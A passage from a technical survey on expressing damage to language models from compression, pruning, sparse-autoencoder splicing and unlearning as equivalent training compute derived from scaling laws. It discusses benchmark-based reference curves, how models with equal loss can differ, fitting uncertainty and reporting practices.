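at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by 2 points on average, although the error on GSM8K was 5.6 points. Predicting the loss first and then the accuracy did worse, because the errors of the two steps compounded. These results don't really contradict the 39%. They come from twelve popular benchmarks and one consistent training recipe, with the near-chance models left out, and those are the conditions in which a benchmark is most likely to behave.

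### Compute equivalents from benchmark scores

The law of Krajewski and colleagues can be inverted in the same way as a loss curve. If an intervention lowers the corrected accuracy from Q_0 to Q_1, then

recovered fraction = (ln Q_0 / ln Q_1)^(1/α).

Researchers have mostly used equivalent compute to measure improvements. For instance, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares ways of selecting training data by how much compute each one saves in reaching the same accuracy.

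An early version of the idea, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), combined the benchmark scores of many existing public models into a few underlying measures of ability. Within each model family, the main measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so one can build a reference curve without training any models or knowing their losses. But the line differs between families because some gain more ability from the same compute, so a damaged model has to be compared with others from its own family.

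*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* used its MMLU curve to estimate that retrieval from the training data was equivalent to using 4.86 times the compute on average. The multiplier varied a lot by subject. For the largest model, it was 1.55 on the humanities and 3.5 on science and mathematics.

The published multipliers rise with model size from 5.3 to 7.2, then fall to 2.9. This pattern may come from the calculation, which uses the curve to convert the improved score to compute but then divides by the compute the base model actually used. Any gap between the base model's score and the curve therefore distorts the ratio. Using the curve to convert both scores, as Roland and colleagues do with losses, gives multipliers that fall steadily from 7.8 to about 4.0. The largest base model's accuracy was 1.4 points below the curve, and that gap lowers its multiplier by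 more than a quarter.

For assistants, a benchmark curve may work better than one based on loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of fine-tuned models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. This ceiling rose consistently with compute, while base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. Part of the contrast may come from comparing the best of many fine-tuned models with individual base models. Still, the ceiling is closer to the steady rise that a reference curve needs.

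The estimated ceilings on benchmark scores also change over time, at least in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on a set of hard math problems rose from 3% in the earliest period to 94% in the latest. A developer who used the old curve would greatly overestimate the compute equivalent to a recent model's score. The ceilings were fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks.

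The benchmark version is better when the intervention changes what the model is trained to do, as safety fine-tuning does, or when the developer doesn't release token probabilities. It is also better for measuring a particular skill, such as arithmetic after layer removal. The reference models should come from the same family, have the same fine-tuning, and be tested in the same format, and the scores should be well away from both chance and the ceiling. Measuring light damage takes thousands of questions. Small or badly damaged models often score near chance, and in that case the loss on the correct answers, converted with its own reference curve, is more informative than accuracy.

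## How can two models with the same loss differ?

Two models with the same loss can store different facts, give different answers and respond differently to further training. The calculation doesn't guarantee that a damaged model with a recovered fraction of 10% behaves like an undamaged one trained with a tenth of the compute. Vaintrob, who proposes comparing a spliced model with a naturally weaker one, treats this as an open question. The evidence so far suggests that the assumption of similar behavior holds for some broad patterns, such as which abilities are lost first, but is unreliable for particular subjects and tasks.

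### Errors of the same size can do different damage

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the original activation, and experiments on GPT-2 small in early 2024 showed that this error doesn't behave like random noise. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction, and raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. A few tokens with very high KL couldn't explain the gap, because the whole distribution of KL values had shifted upward.

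Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but attributed much of the gap to the choice of comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a completely random direction poorly represents a realistic mistake. They instead generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the activation along the difference between the vectors in each pair. In the middle of the network, this changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction did, but the match varied considerably at other layers.

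Reconstruction errors are therefore probably not much more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size, but they aren't random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders also have high error on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones.

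This partly supports measuring damage by the loss, which reflects harm that the distance between activations doesn't capture. Lee and Heimersheim also tested autoencoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions. These autoencoders' reconstructions are generally further from the original activations but change the predictions little. But if GPT-4 with an autoencoder spliced in keeps failing in certain contexts, a model trained with a tenth of the compute may fail in different ones.

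### An average can hide where the damage is

Suppose an intervention raises the average loss of Chudnovsky and colleagues' 344-million-parameter model by 0.14 nats, which gives a recovered fraction of about 50%. This increase could be spread over all tokens or concentrated in a few.

| Share of tokens affected | Rise in loss on those tokens (nats) | Fall in the right token's probability there | Rise in average loss (nats) | Recovered fraction |
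|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 1.15-fold | 0.14 | 50% |
| One in 10 | 1.4 | 4-fold | 0.14 | 50% |
| One in 50 | 7 | 1,100-fold | 0.14 | 50% |

In the last row, the affected tokens might all belong to one subject. If the model's loss on that subject was average before the damage, it is now 9.9 nats, close to the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. The model has lost almost all its ability to predict text on that subject and is undamaged on everything else. Training an ordinary model with half the compute wouldn't produce that pattern.

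Pruning can damage a multilingual model much more in one language than in another. *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (2024) reports results for BLOOM-7b1 pruned with Wanda, a method that chooses which weights to delete by their effect on a sample of text. Perplexity rose by 15% in English and 103% in Arabic, which correspond to loss increases of 0.14 and 0.71 nats. A developer who tested only in English would miss most of the damage. A version of the method designed to protect every language avoided this imbalance, keeping the rise in perplexity between 11% and 14% in all six languages tested.

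Damage can also be uneven across the tokens within one kind of text. Felicio measured this by dividing the average of √KL over all tokens by the square root of the average KL. The ratio is 1 if every token has the same KL, and √s if the KL is spread equally over a share s of the tokens and is zero on the rest. It was 0.38 on solutions to school mathematics problems and 0.75 on natural text, as if all the damage were spread equally over 14% of the tokens in the solutions and 56% in the natural text. The model is nearly certain of most tokens in a worked solution, so most of the divergence comes from the few it is uncertain about.

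Shilov and colleagues wanted the damage from removing biology to be concentrated in that subject, but not in a handful of its tokens. Before measuring the loss, they trained a correction that adds a fixed number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, whatever the context. If the deletion had only made the word "enzyme" improbable everywhere, the correction would repair the damage. They chose the numbers to minimize the loss on biology plus 100 times the loss on other text, so that the correction wouldn't improve biology by making everything else worse.

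A token-by-token plot of the corrected losses shows that, after gradient masking, more biology tokens had moderately high losses, without a long tail of extreme ones. The high average therefore wasn't caused by a few extreme tokens, but the damage could still be uneven within biology. For example, the model could predict text about genetics poorly and text about ecology well.

### Answers that change while the score stays the same

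Increases and decreases in loss on individual tokens can cancel out in the average, just as accuracy stays the same when equal numbers of answers flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right. After quantization, a model gives the right token a higher probability in some places and a lower one in others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* plots these changes on Wikipedia text, where they look like symmetric noise added to the original log-probabilities, and argues that perplexity can hide them.

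The cancellation isn't complete, however. For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the changes in log-probability. So if loss rises by 0.01 nats on text where the rise equals KL, the losses on individual tokens typically change by √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14 nats, 14 times the change in the average.

Multiple-choice answers change too. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Many wrong answers became right because a model's top option has a smaller lead over the second when it is wrong, so the same noise changes wrong answers more often. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's lead was 0.76 in probability when the top option was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

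One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, the compressed model loses 30 of the 600 right answers and changes 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Compressed models with many flips did worse on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, so flips can matter even when accuracy holds.

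These results show that a quantized model differs from the original, but they don't show that it differs from an ordinary model of equal loss. Two separately trained models would probably answer even more questions differently.

Felicio compares two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL from the original on mathematics problems, 0.10 nats, and changed nearly the same share of its top token choices. The copy made by deleting the smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy on those problems, while the copy pruned with Wanda gained 4.8. The copies matched on KL rather than loss, but the gap between them shows how much accuracy can depend on which tokens change.

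### Equal loss before fine-tuning, unequal results after it

Undamaged models with equal loss can also differ in how well they learn something new. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and they trained the models until they had nearly reached it. They then tested how well the models adapted to classification tasks.

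Longer training improved the results even after the pretraining loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models trained normally also beat models trained with an extra objective meant to spoil later learning. Among models with equal loss, those whose loss changed least when the weights changed slightly tended to do better. The differences were clearest close to the minimum loss. Models trained on real text don't reach that minimum, so the differences may be smaller in practice.

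*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-2-1B trained with different weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero during training. The version with the usual weight decay of 0.1 had a pretraining loss of 2.609 nats, and those with 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706. The two with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning. By the Chinchilla law, the version with 1.0 would have a recovered fraction of roughly 40% relative to the version with 0.1, but a developer who planned to fine-tune the model would have been wrong to reject it for that reason.

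### What the loss is made of

Part of a model's loss depends on how it ranks the possible next tokens, and part on how it spreads its probability among them. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate the two. At each position, they count how many wrong tokens the model rates above the right one. Let p_e be the share of positions where this count is e, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the right token gets at those positions. If S is the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e = Q_e / S, then

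L = −Σ p_e·ln p_e + Σ p_e·ln(p_e / q_e) − ln S.

The first term, error-entropy, depends only on the ranking. It is low when the right token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is the top rank. The second term, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between how often the right token has each rank and how much probability the model gives it at that rank. The third term, confidence, is the logarithm of S and is subtracted.

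In work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Yan and colleagues measured the terms of the loss in 32 models from three families, on Wikipedia, web text and code. Only error-entropy consistently followed a power law in model size. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. The researchers offer this as the reason loss falls more slowly than expected at large scale.

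The evidence for a new scaling law is weaker than the evidence for the decomposition. Across all the models on Wikipedia, a straight line on logarithmic axes explains 86% of the variance in error-entropy, only slightly more than the 84% it explains in the whole loss. Within single model families, the line sometimes fits the whole loss better. These lines also lack an irreducible term, the usual way to account for the slowdown.

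The decomposition suggests one way equivalent compute could mislead. Suppose only two tokens can come next at each position, and a model correctly gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Its loss is 0.611 nats, all of it error-entropy. An intervention then doubles the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 84% and 16%. The tokens' ranking and the error-entropy stay the same, but the loss rises to 0.677 nats. The increase is all in the self-alignment term, and the confidence term doesn't change despite its name.

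In the 344-million-parameter model, a rise of 0.066 nats lowers the recovered fraction to about 70%. Halving the scores would bring it back to 100%. Damage to a model's confidence alone could therefore reduce its equivalent compute by almost a third, even though rescaling the scores by a single number would repair it. This is an inference from the decomposition, and none of the damage studies described so far has isolated such a case.

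Researchers could check for overconfidence by fitting that one number, called a temperature, on separate text before they measure the loss. They would need to do the same for the reference models. The correction that Shilov and colleagues used can't replace this step, because it adds the same amount to a token's score in every context, whereas overconfidence favours different tokens in different contexts. A temperature can't repair a worse ranking, which was part of the damage from RLHF in Li and colleagues' tests.

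A model's loss can even get worse while it gets better at choosing between answers. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) includes ordinary next-token models that overfitted, so their loss on new text began to rise. Their equivalent compute therefore fell, but their benchmark scores often kept improving because the gap in loss between the right option and the wrong ones kept widening.

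### Comparing a damaged model with its counterpart

One defence of equivalent compute is that a summary doesn't have to capture everything, and loss does summarize a lot about undamaged models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots benchmark results against validation loss and shows that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fall on a single curve. It is still unknown whether damaged models fall on that curve too.

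A direct test would match a damaged model with an undamaged one of equal loss and compare them task by task. It should include a second undamaged model with the same loss but a different random initialization, to show how much such models normally differ. Nobody appears to have published this test on a broad set of tasks, but several studies have done parts of it.

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared pruned models with smaller models trained separately. Pruning more than about 30% of the weights noticeably reduced the models' ability to recall facts from pretraining. Models with 60 to 70% of their weights pruned could still use information given in the prompt, even when it contradicted what they had learned. Among the separately trained models, too, fact recall declined with size well before the ability to use the prompt did. This broadly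 supports the assumption, although the paper matched the models by size rather than loss.

Shilov and colleagues matched models by their loss on general knowledge to compare how quickly the models relearned biology, but they didn't compare the models' performance on other tasks.

The largest study of what damage removes is by Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways, including random noise, pruning and quantization, and tested 16 tasks with short answers. For each model and kind of damage, they fitted

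share of ability left = e^(−n·h),

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. Ability here means accuracy above chance, relative to the undamaged model. Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order under pruning and quantization was also close to the order under random damage, at 0.875.

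Tasks failed sooner when the undamaged model scored the right answer only slightly above the alternatives, and damaged models lost facts with rare answers before facts with common answers. The required format mattered even more. When a model had to write its answer twice in a fixed template, 83% of its errors at intermediate damage broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. A score that counts every template error as a wrong answer would therefore overstate how much knowledge the model had lost.

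One number can describe a damaged model fairly well if each task has its own curve. Wang and Bagci estimated h from four tasks and used it to predict accuracy after compression on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points when each task had its own fragility, and 20 to 21 when every task was assumed to lose the same share of ability. But the common order didn't carry over between models under GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, and it was less reliable for long answers such as code and multi-step reasoning.

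These comparisons are all between damaged models, which could share a pattern that undamaged weak models don't have. The Qwen3 figures from Zheng and colleagues allow a rough check on one benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter base model, rounded to 4 bits, scored 69.2 on MMLU. Interpolation between the undamaged 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter base models gives a score of about 65 for an undamaged model with the same loss. The recovered fraction is about 76% calculated from MMLU and 58% calculated from loss, so on this test the quantized model kept more ability than expected from its loss.

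## How accurate is the estimate, and what makes it unstable?

Estimates of equivalent compute are precise enough to distinguish light damage from heavy damage, but often not a recovered fraction of 20% from one of 30%. The conversion turns a small error in loss into a large error in compute, and the reference curve is fitted to limited data. For a model trained with as much compute as Chinchilla, two published fits give recovered fractions of 27% and 21% after a 0.05-nat rise in loss. The uncertainty within the second fit is larger than the difference between the two.

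### A hundredth of a nat

The table gives the compute penalties for two small rises in loss. It assumes three models on the same compute-optimal frontier, with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154.

| Reducible loss (nats) | Training compute relative to the first row | Penalty for 0.01 nats | Penalty for 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 12% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 91 | 23% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 36,000 | 46% | 93% |

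Lowering the reducible loss from 0.50 to 0.49 nats takes 14% more compute, but lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 requires about doubling the compute, so the same increase in loss gives a better model a higher penalty.

This is what the measure is meant to show developers. If a developer doubles a training budget to reduce loss by 0.01 nats and quantization adds 0.01 nats back, the benefit of the extra spending is lost. For users, however, the change is the same in all three cases, with each token about 1% less probable on average. Users may not notice a 46% penalty in the best model, so a developer who treats the penalty as a measure of usefulness might reject a good compression method.

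The same steepness magnifies measurement errors. Bushnaq and colleagues report losses of 2.71 and 2.72 nats for a recovered fraction of 82.4%. Because both losses are rounded, the actual gap between them could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.02 nats. A reader with only the rounded losses and the slope of the curve could narrow the fraction only to between 68% and 100%.

### Refitting the Chinchilla law

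The best-known scaling law had the wrong constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 of the original training runs from a published scatter plot, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. They left out five outliers and refitted the law.

The published constants fitted the recovered data badly, for two reasons. The paper rounded the exponent for training tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original team's software also stopped before finding the best fit, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This early stop made the reported uncertainty far too small. The team's interval for the growth of the optimal model size was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer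 than 500.

The last five rows below are calculated from the two sets of constants, for a compute-optimal model with Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (nats) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for tokens | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss (nats) | 0.224 | 0.157 |
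| Recovered fraction after a rise of 0.01 nats | 75% | 71% |
| Recovered fraction after a rise of 0.05 nats | 27% | 21% |
| Recovered fraction after a rise of 0.25 nats | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The refit's estimate of the irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the reducible loss at this scale. If that estimate is off by up to one standard error and everything else is right, the recovered fraction after a 0.05-nat rise is between 15% and 26%. If it is off by up to two, the fraction is between 10% and 31%.

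This range is somewhat too wide because the constants don't vary independently. A fit with a higher irreducible loss usually also has a higher exponent, which partly offsets the smaller reducible loss. Between the two fits in the table, the reducible loss falls by 30%, but the slope of the curve at the undamaged model falls by only 20%. A better method is to refit the law to random samples of the training runs and convert the damaged model's loss with each fit. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 4,000 such samples to get their standard errors, so the conversions would add little work.

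A few runs can shift the estimated irreducible loss by more than its standard error. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, it rose to 1.89 nats, more than two standard errors above their main estimate. An error in the irreducible loss also matters more as models improve, because the reducible loss shrinks while the error stays the same. For a model with 0.1 nats of reducible loss, an error of 0.03 nats is 30% of the reducible loss.

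### Curves that fit equally well

Even a perfect search for the best fit leaves the curve uncertain beyond the data. Researchers usually fit a scaling law by starting from a grid of guesses, improving each one, and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, did this for four published series of models, then looked for other constants that fitted the same data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The compute needed for the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

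The standard fit's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so some of that spread comes from poor optimization. But the ambiguity remains even when the optimization is nearly perfect. On artificial data, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum differed 75-fold in compute at the same distance.

Forecasts can still be accurate. The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a series of open models trained with a single recipe. Before the largest run finished, the team published a prediction of its final loss based on models trained with 300 times less compute. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss. This is one of the four series that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined, so a good forecast doesn't mean the data had ruled out the alternatives. Even a 0.2% error matters when measuring damage in compute. In a model with a total loss of 2 nats and a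 reducible loss of 0.25 nats, it corresponds to about 10% of the compute.

For most damage estimates, the ambiguity is much smaller than these factors suggest. If some reference models are better than the damaged model and some are worse, every good fit has to pass close to them, so the fits will nearly agree. The ambiguity is greatest when a developer has trained only small reference models and wants to estimate damage to a very large one. Extrapolating toward weaker models, as in the 7,000-fold slowdown for filtered medical text, depends less on the irreducible loss and more on whether such weak models follow a power law at all. The power law must fail eventually, because it gives an infinite loss at zero compute, while an untrained model does no worse than roughly uniform guessing.

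### Which undamaged models?

The compute exponent varies widely between published studies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 for small transformers, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that an earlier study found with the same tokenizer and similar data. They note that the Chinchilla figure of 0.154 came from a different tokenizer and different data. The table shows what each exponent implies when loss rises by 0.05 nats in a model with 0.25 nats of reducible loss.

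| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 14% |
| Chinchilla, original constants | 0.154 | 30.5% |
| Liu and Gore, theoretical value | 0.167 | 33% |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 36% |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 0.317 | 56% |

The comparison is slightly artificial because a change in the exponent would normally come with a change in the reducible loss. But it shows why a developer shouldn't use an exponent from someone else's paper.

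The theoretical value comes from Liu and Gore (2026), who argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent doesn't really vary. They say the loss from limited training falls with the cube root of training time, because of how a model converts scores into probabilities. The loss from limited size falls with the cube root of the number of parameters, if the network has the best ratio of width to depth. Together, these make the reducible loss fall with the sixth root of compute, so the recovered fraction is (R / (R + ΔL))^6. Data and architecture would then affect only the size of the loss terms, and the irreducible loss would be the only constant left to estimate. Their law fits the Chinchilla data and another series of models well, but they present it as a hypothesis. If it is right, exponents far from 1/6 would have to come from errors in the irreducible loss, or from models too small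 to follow the law.

Reference models with a different tokenizer cause a more basic problem, because loss per token depends on token length. If the tokens were 10% longer, a model with a loss of 2.71 nats per token would have a loss of 2.98, even if it predicted the same text equally well. Treating this difference as damage would remove most of the model's estimated equivalent compute. Measuring loss per byte of text avoids the problem. If every model has the same tokenizer, either unit gives the same recovered fraction, because switching units changes the rise in loss and the reducible loss by the same factor.

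The reference models may also be worse than they should be for their compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, studied a popular way to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point. The true curve isn't a parabola, so the lowest point can be in the wrong place even with noise-free data. Applied to Meta's published results for Llama 3, the method gives a token count about 60% too high for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Czech and colleagues calculated that a correctly balanced model would reach the same loss with 6.5% less compute, which is in effect a compute penalty for a planning error.

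If every reference model wastes 6.5% of its compute, a damaged model that really recovers 30% will appear to recover 32%. This error is small compared with the others, but it can be larger. Czech and colleagues estimated the waste in the original Chinchilla data at 38% before they removed badly placed runs and 12.5% afterwards. With 38% waste, the same damaged model would appear to recover 48%. The error largely cancels if the original model was trained with the same imbalance and its compute is also read off the reference curve.

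### Training curves that bend

A single training run doesn't follow one power law either. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that improvement slows abruptly early in training. On logarithmic axes, the loss follows one straight line, bends, and then follows a much flatter one. They saw this in their own models of 14 to 472 million parameters and in open models with 1 and 7 billion. They attribute the slowdown to training examples increasingly pulling the parameters in opposite directions, so that lowering the loss on some tokens raises it on others.

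After the bend, the loss at step T is roughly

L(T) = L_d·(t_d / T)^r,

where t_d is the step at which the bend occurs, L_d is the loss there, and r is the slope of the flatter line. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the bend is at step 4,600 and a loss of 2.64 nats, and r is 0.053. By this formula, it comes less than 1% of the way through the run. Light damage is therefore unaffected. For very heavy damage, extending the flat line back past the bend would put the equivalent compute too low and make the model look even worse than it is.

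Liu and Gore describe training curves differently, as a single power law that approaches a floor specific to each model. Such a curve also flattens on logarithmic axes, so both descriptions are reasons not to draw one straight line through a whole run.

The pattern in which better models get higher penalties can reverse when a smaller model is on the flatter part of its training curve. In Mircea and colleagues' runs, the 14-million-parameter model finished at 3.88 nats with a slope of 0.013, and the 472-million-parameter model finished at 2.80 nats with a slope of 0.035. Measured on each model's own training curve, a rise of 0.05 nats leaves the smaller model with the equivalent of 37% of its compute and the larger one with 60%. The smaller model had almost stopped improving by the end, so even slight damage is equivalent to losing a large share of its compute. On a compute-optimal frontier,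 the smaller model would have the lower penalty.

### Why a price in FLOPs ages

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, so an equivalent compute stated in FLOPs goes out of date. The recovered fraction stays valid longer because it is a ratio. If a new method halves the compute needed at every scale, it halves the equivalent compute of both the damaged and undamaged models, so the fraction doesn't change.

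However, some of the largest improvements have depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small transformers without various modern components and found that most components saved less than half the compute. At small scale, all the changes they tested together improved efficiency less than tenfold, even including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time.

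The gap between transformers and LSTMs grew with compute. At a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 nats, 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The transformer and the better balance between parameters and data that followed the Chinchilla work account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

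The same two measurements show how much a recovered fraction can depend on the reference architecture. Suppose damage raises a model's reducible loss from 2.5 nats to 3.4. The recovered fraction is then about 3.7 times (29/7.9) as large with transformers as the reference as it is with LSTMs. Nobody today would choose LSTMs as the reference, but a future architecture with a steeper curve could change current percentages in the same way.

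Converting a penalty into months of progress can make it easier to picture. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor g each year, then

months lost = 12 × ln(slowdown factor) / ln(g).

The difficulty is choosing g. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They used three generations of Llama models to estimate how much ability increases with compute, and attributed the rest of the progress to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no fall to 50-fold.

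| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months lost, 10% penalty | Months lost, 50% penalty | Months lost, tenfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, relative to LSTMs) | 1.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 2.8-fold (the estimate they set out to explain) | 1.2 | 8 | 27 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central) | 0.7 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, upper end) | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7 |

A tenfold slowdown could therefore mean a delay of seven months or three years. Developers also increase their budgets, and if compute spending grows fourfold a year on top of the central estimate, the delay is less than nine months.

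The conversion also applies a rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores to penalties mostly measured in loss. Both sets of rates describe past progress, and neither suits the small models in most damage experiments, which may have gained far less from new methods than large ones have. Gundlach and colleagues show that a rate can depend entirely on the baseline chosen for comparison. In their example, a series of ever larger transformers that activate only part of the network for each token becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero.

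### When pretraining is only part of the training

A percentage of pretraining compute used to describe nearly all of a model's training, because developers did little other training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and train on text that other models have written. Tools such as web search add further ability without any training.

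These stages can improve a model much more per FLOP than further pretraining would. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that moving to reasoning models helps about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by ten. If an intervention erased only this reasoning ability, the recovered fraction could therefore be near 100% when measured on web text but about 10% when measured on benchmarks.

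Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions, can distort the denominator, the undamaged model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A distilled model can have a lower loss than its own compute would normally give, so even after some damage it could appear to recover more than 100% of that compute. Roland and colleagues avoid this by also reading the undamaged model's compute off the reference curve. The result then describes how much prediction ability the model has lost, not the share of its actual training budget.

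Pretraining compute remains a reasonable unit for the base model, which the later stages depend on. Reasoning training works well only if the pretrained model is already strong. The loss before reasoning training doesn't show whether that training can make up for damage to the base model or amplifies it.

### What to report

Papers on scaling laws often omit details that readers need to reproduce the results. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys more than 50 papers and offers a checklist covering the form of the law, the models trained, the data and the fitting method. Reproducing a damage estimate requires the same details about the reference curve, plus a few specific to the estimate itself.

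The most important figures to report are the losses before and after the intervention, to at least three decimal places, because anyone with a better scaling curve can use them to recalculate the equivalent compute. The losses mean little without the name of the test text, the tokenizer, and any correction made before the measurement.

A description of the reference curve should include its formula and constants, how many models or checkpoints it is based on, and the range of compute they cover. It should also include whether the models were compute-optimal and had finished their learning rate schedules. If the damaged model's loss is outside the range of the curve's data, a bound such as "more than 50-fold" is safer than a point estimate.

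An interval should cover the choice of curve as well as the noise between runs. Computing one need not take long for a law with three constants, like the one in most of this literature. Mlodozeniec and Frei's program found each end of the range of predictions from near-optimal fits in less than a minute. For the Chinchilla example, a report could give losses of 1.974 and 2.024 nats and a recovered fraction of 21%, with a range of 10 to 31% for two standard errors in the irreducible loss. It should also note that the fit is extrapolated, since the largest models used for it had just over 16 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion.

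The damage estimate should also be broken down by subject, with a separate reference curve for each. Held and colleagues point out that combined test sets give clean trends by averaging over groups of text that behave differently. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, an average over all of Wikipedia would have hidden most of the damage to the model's performance on biology.
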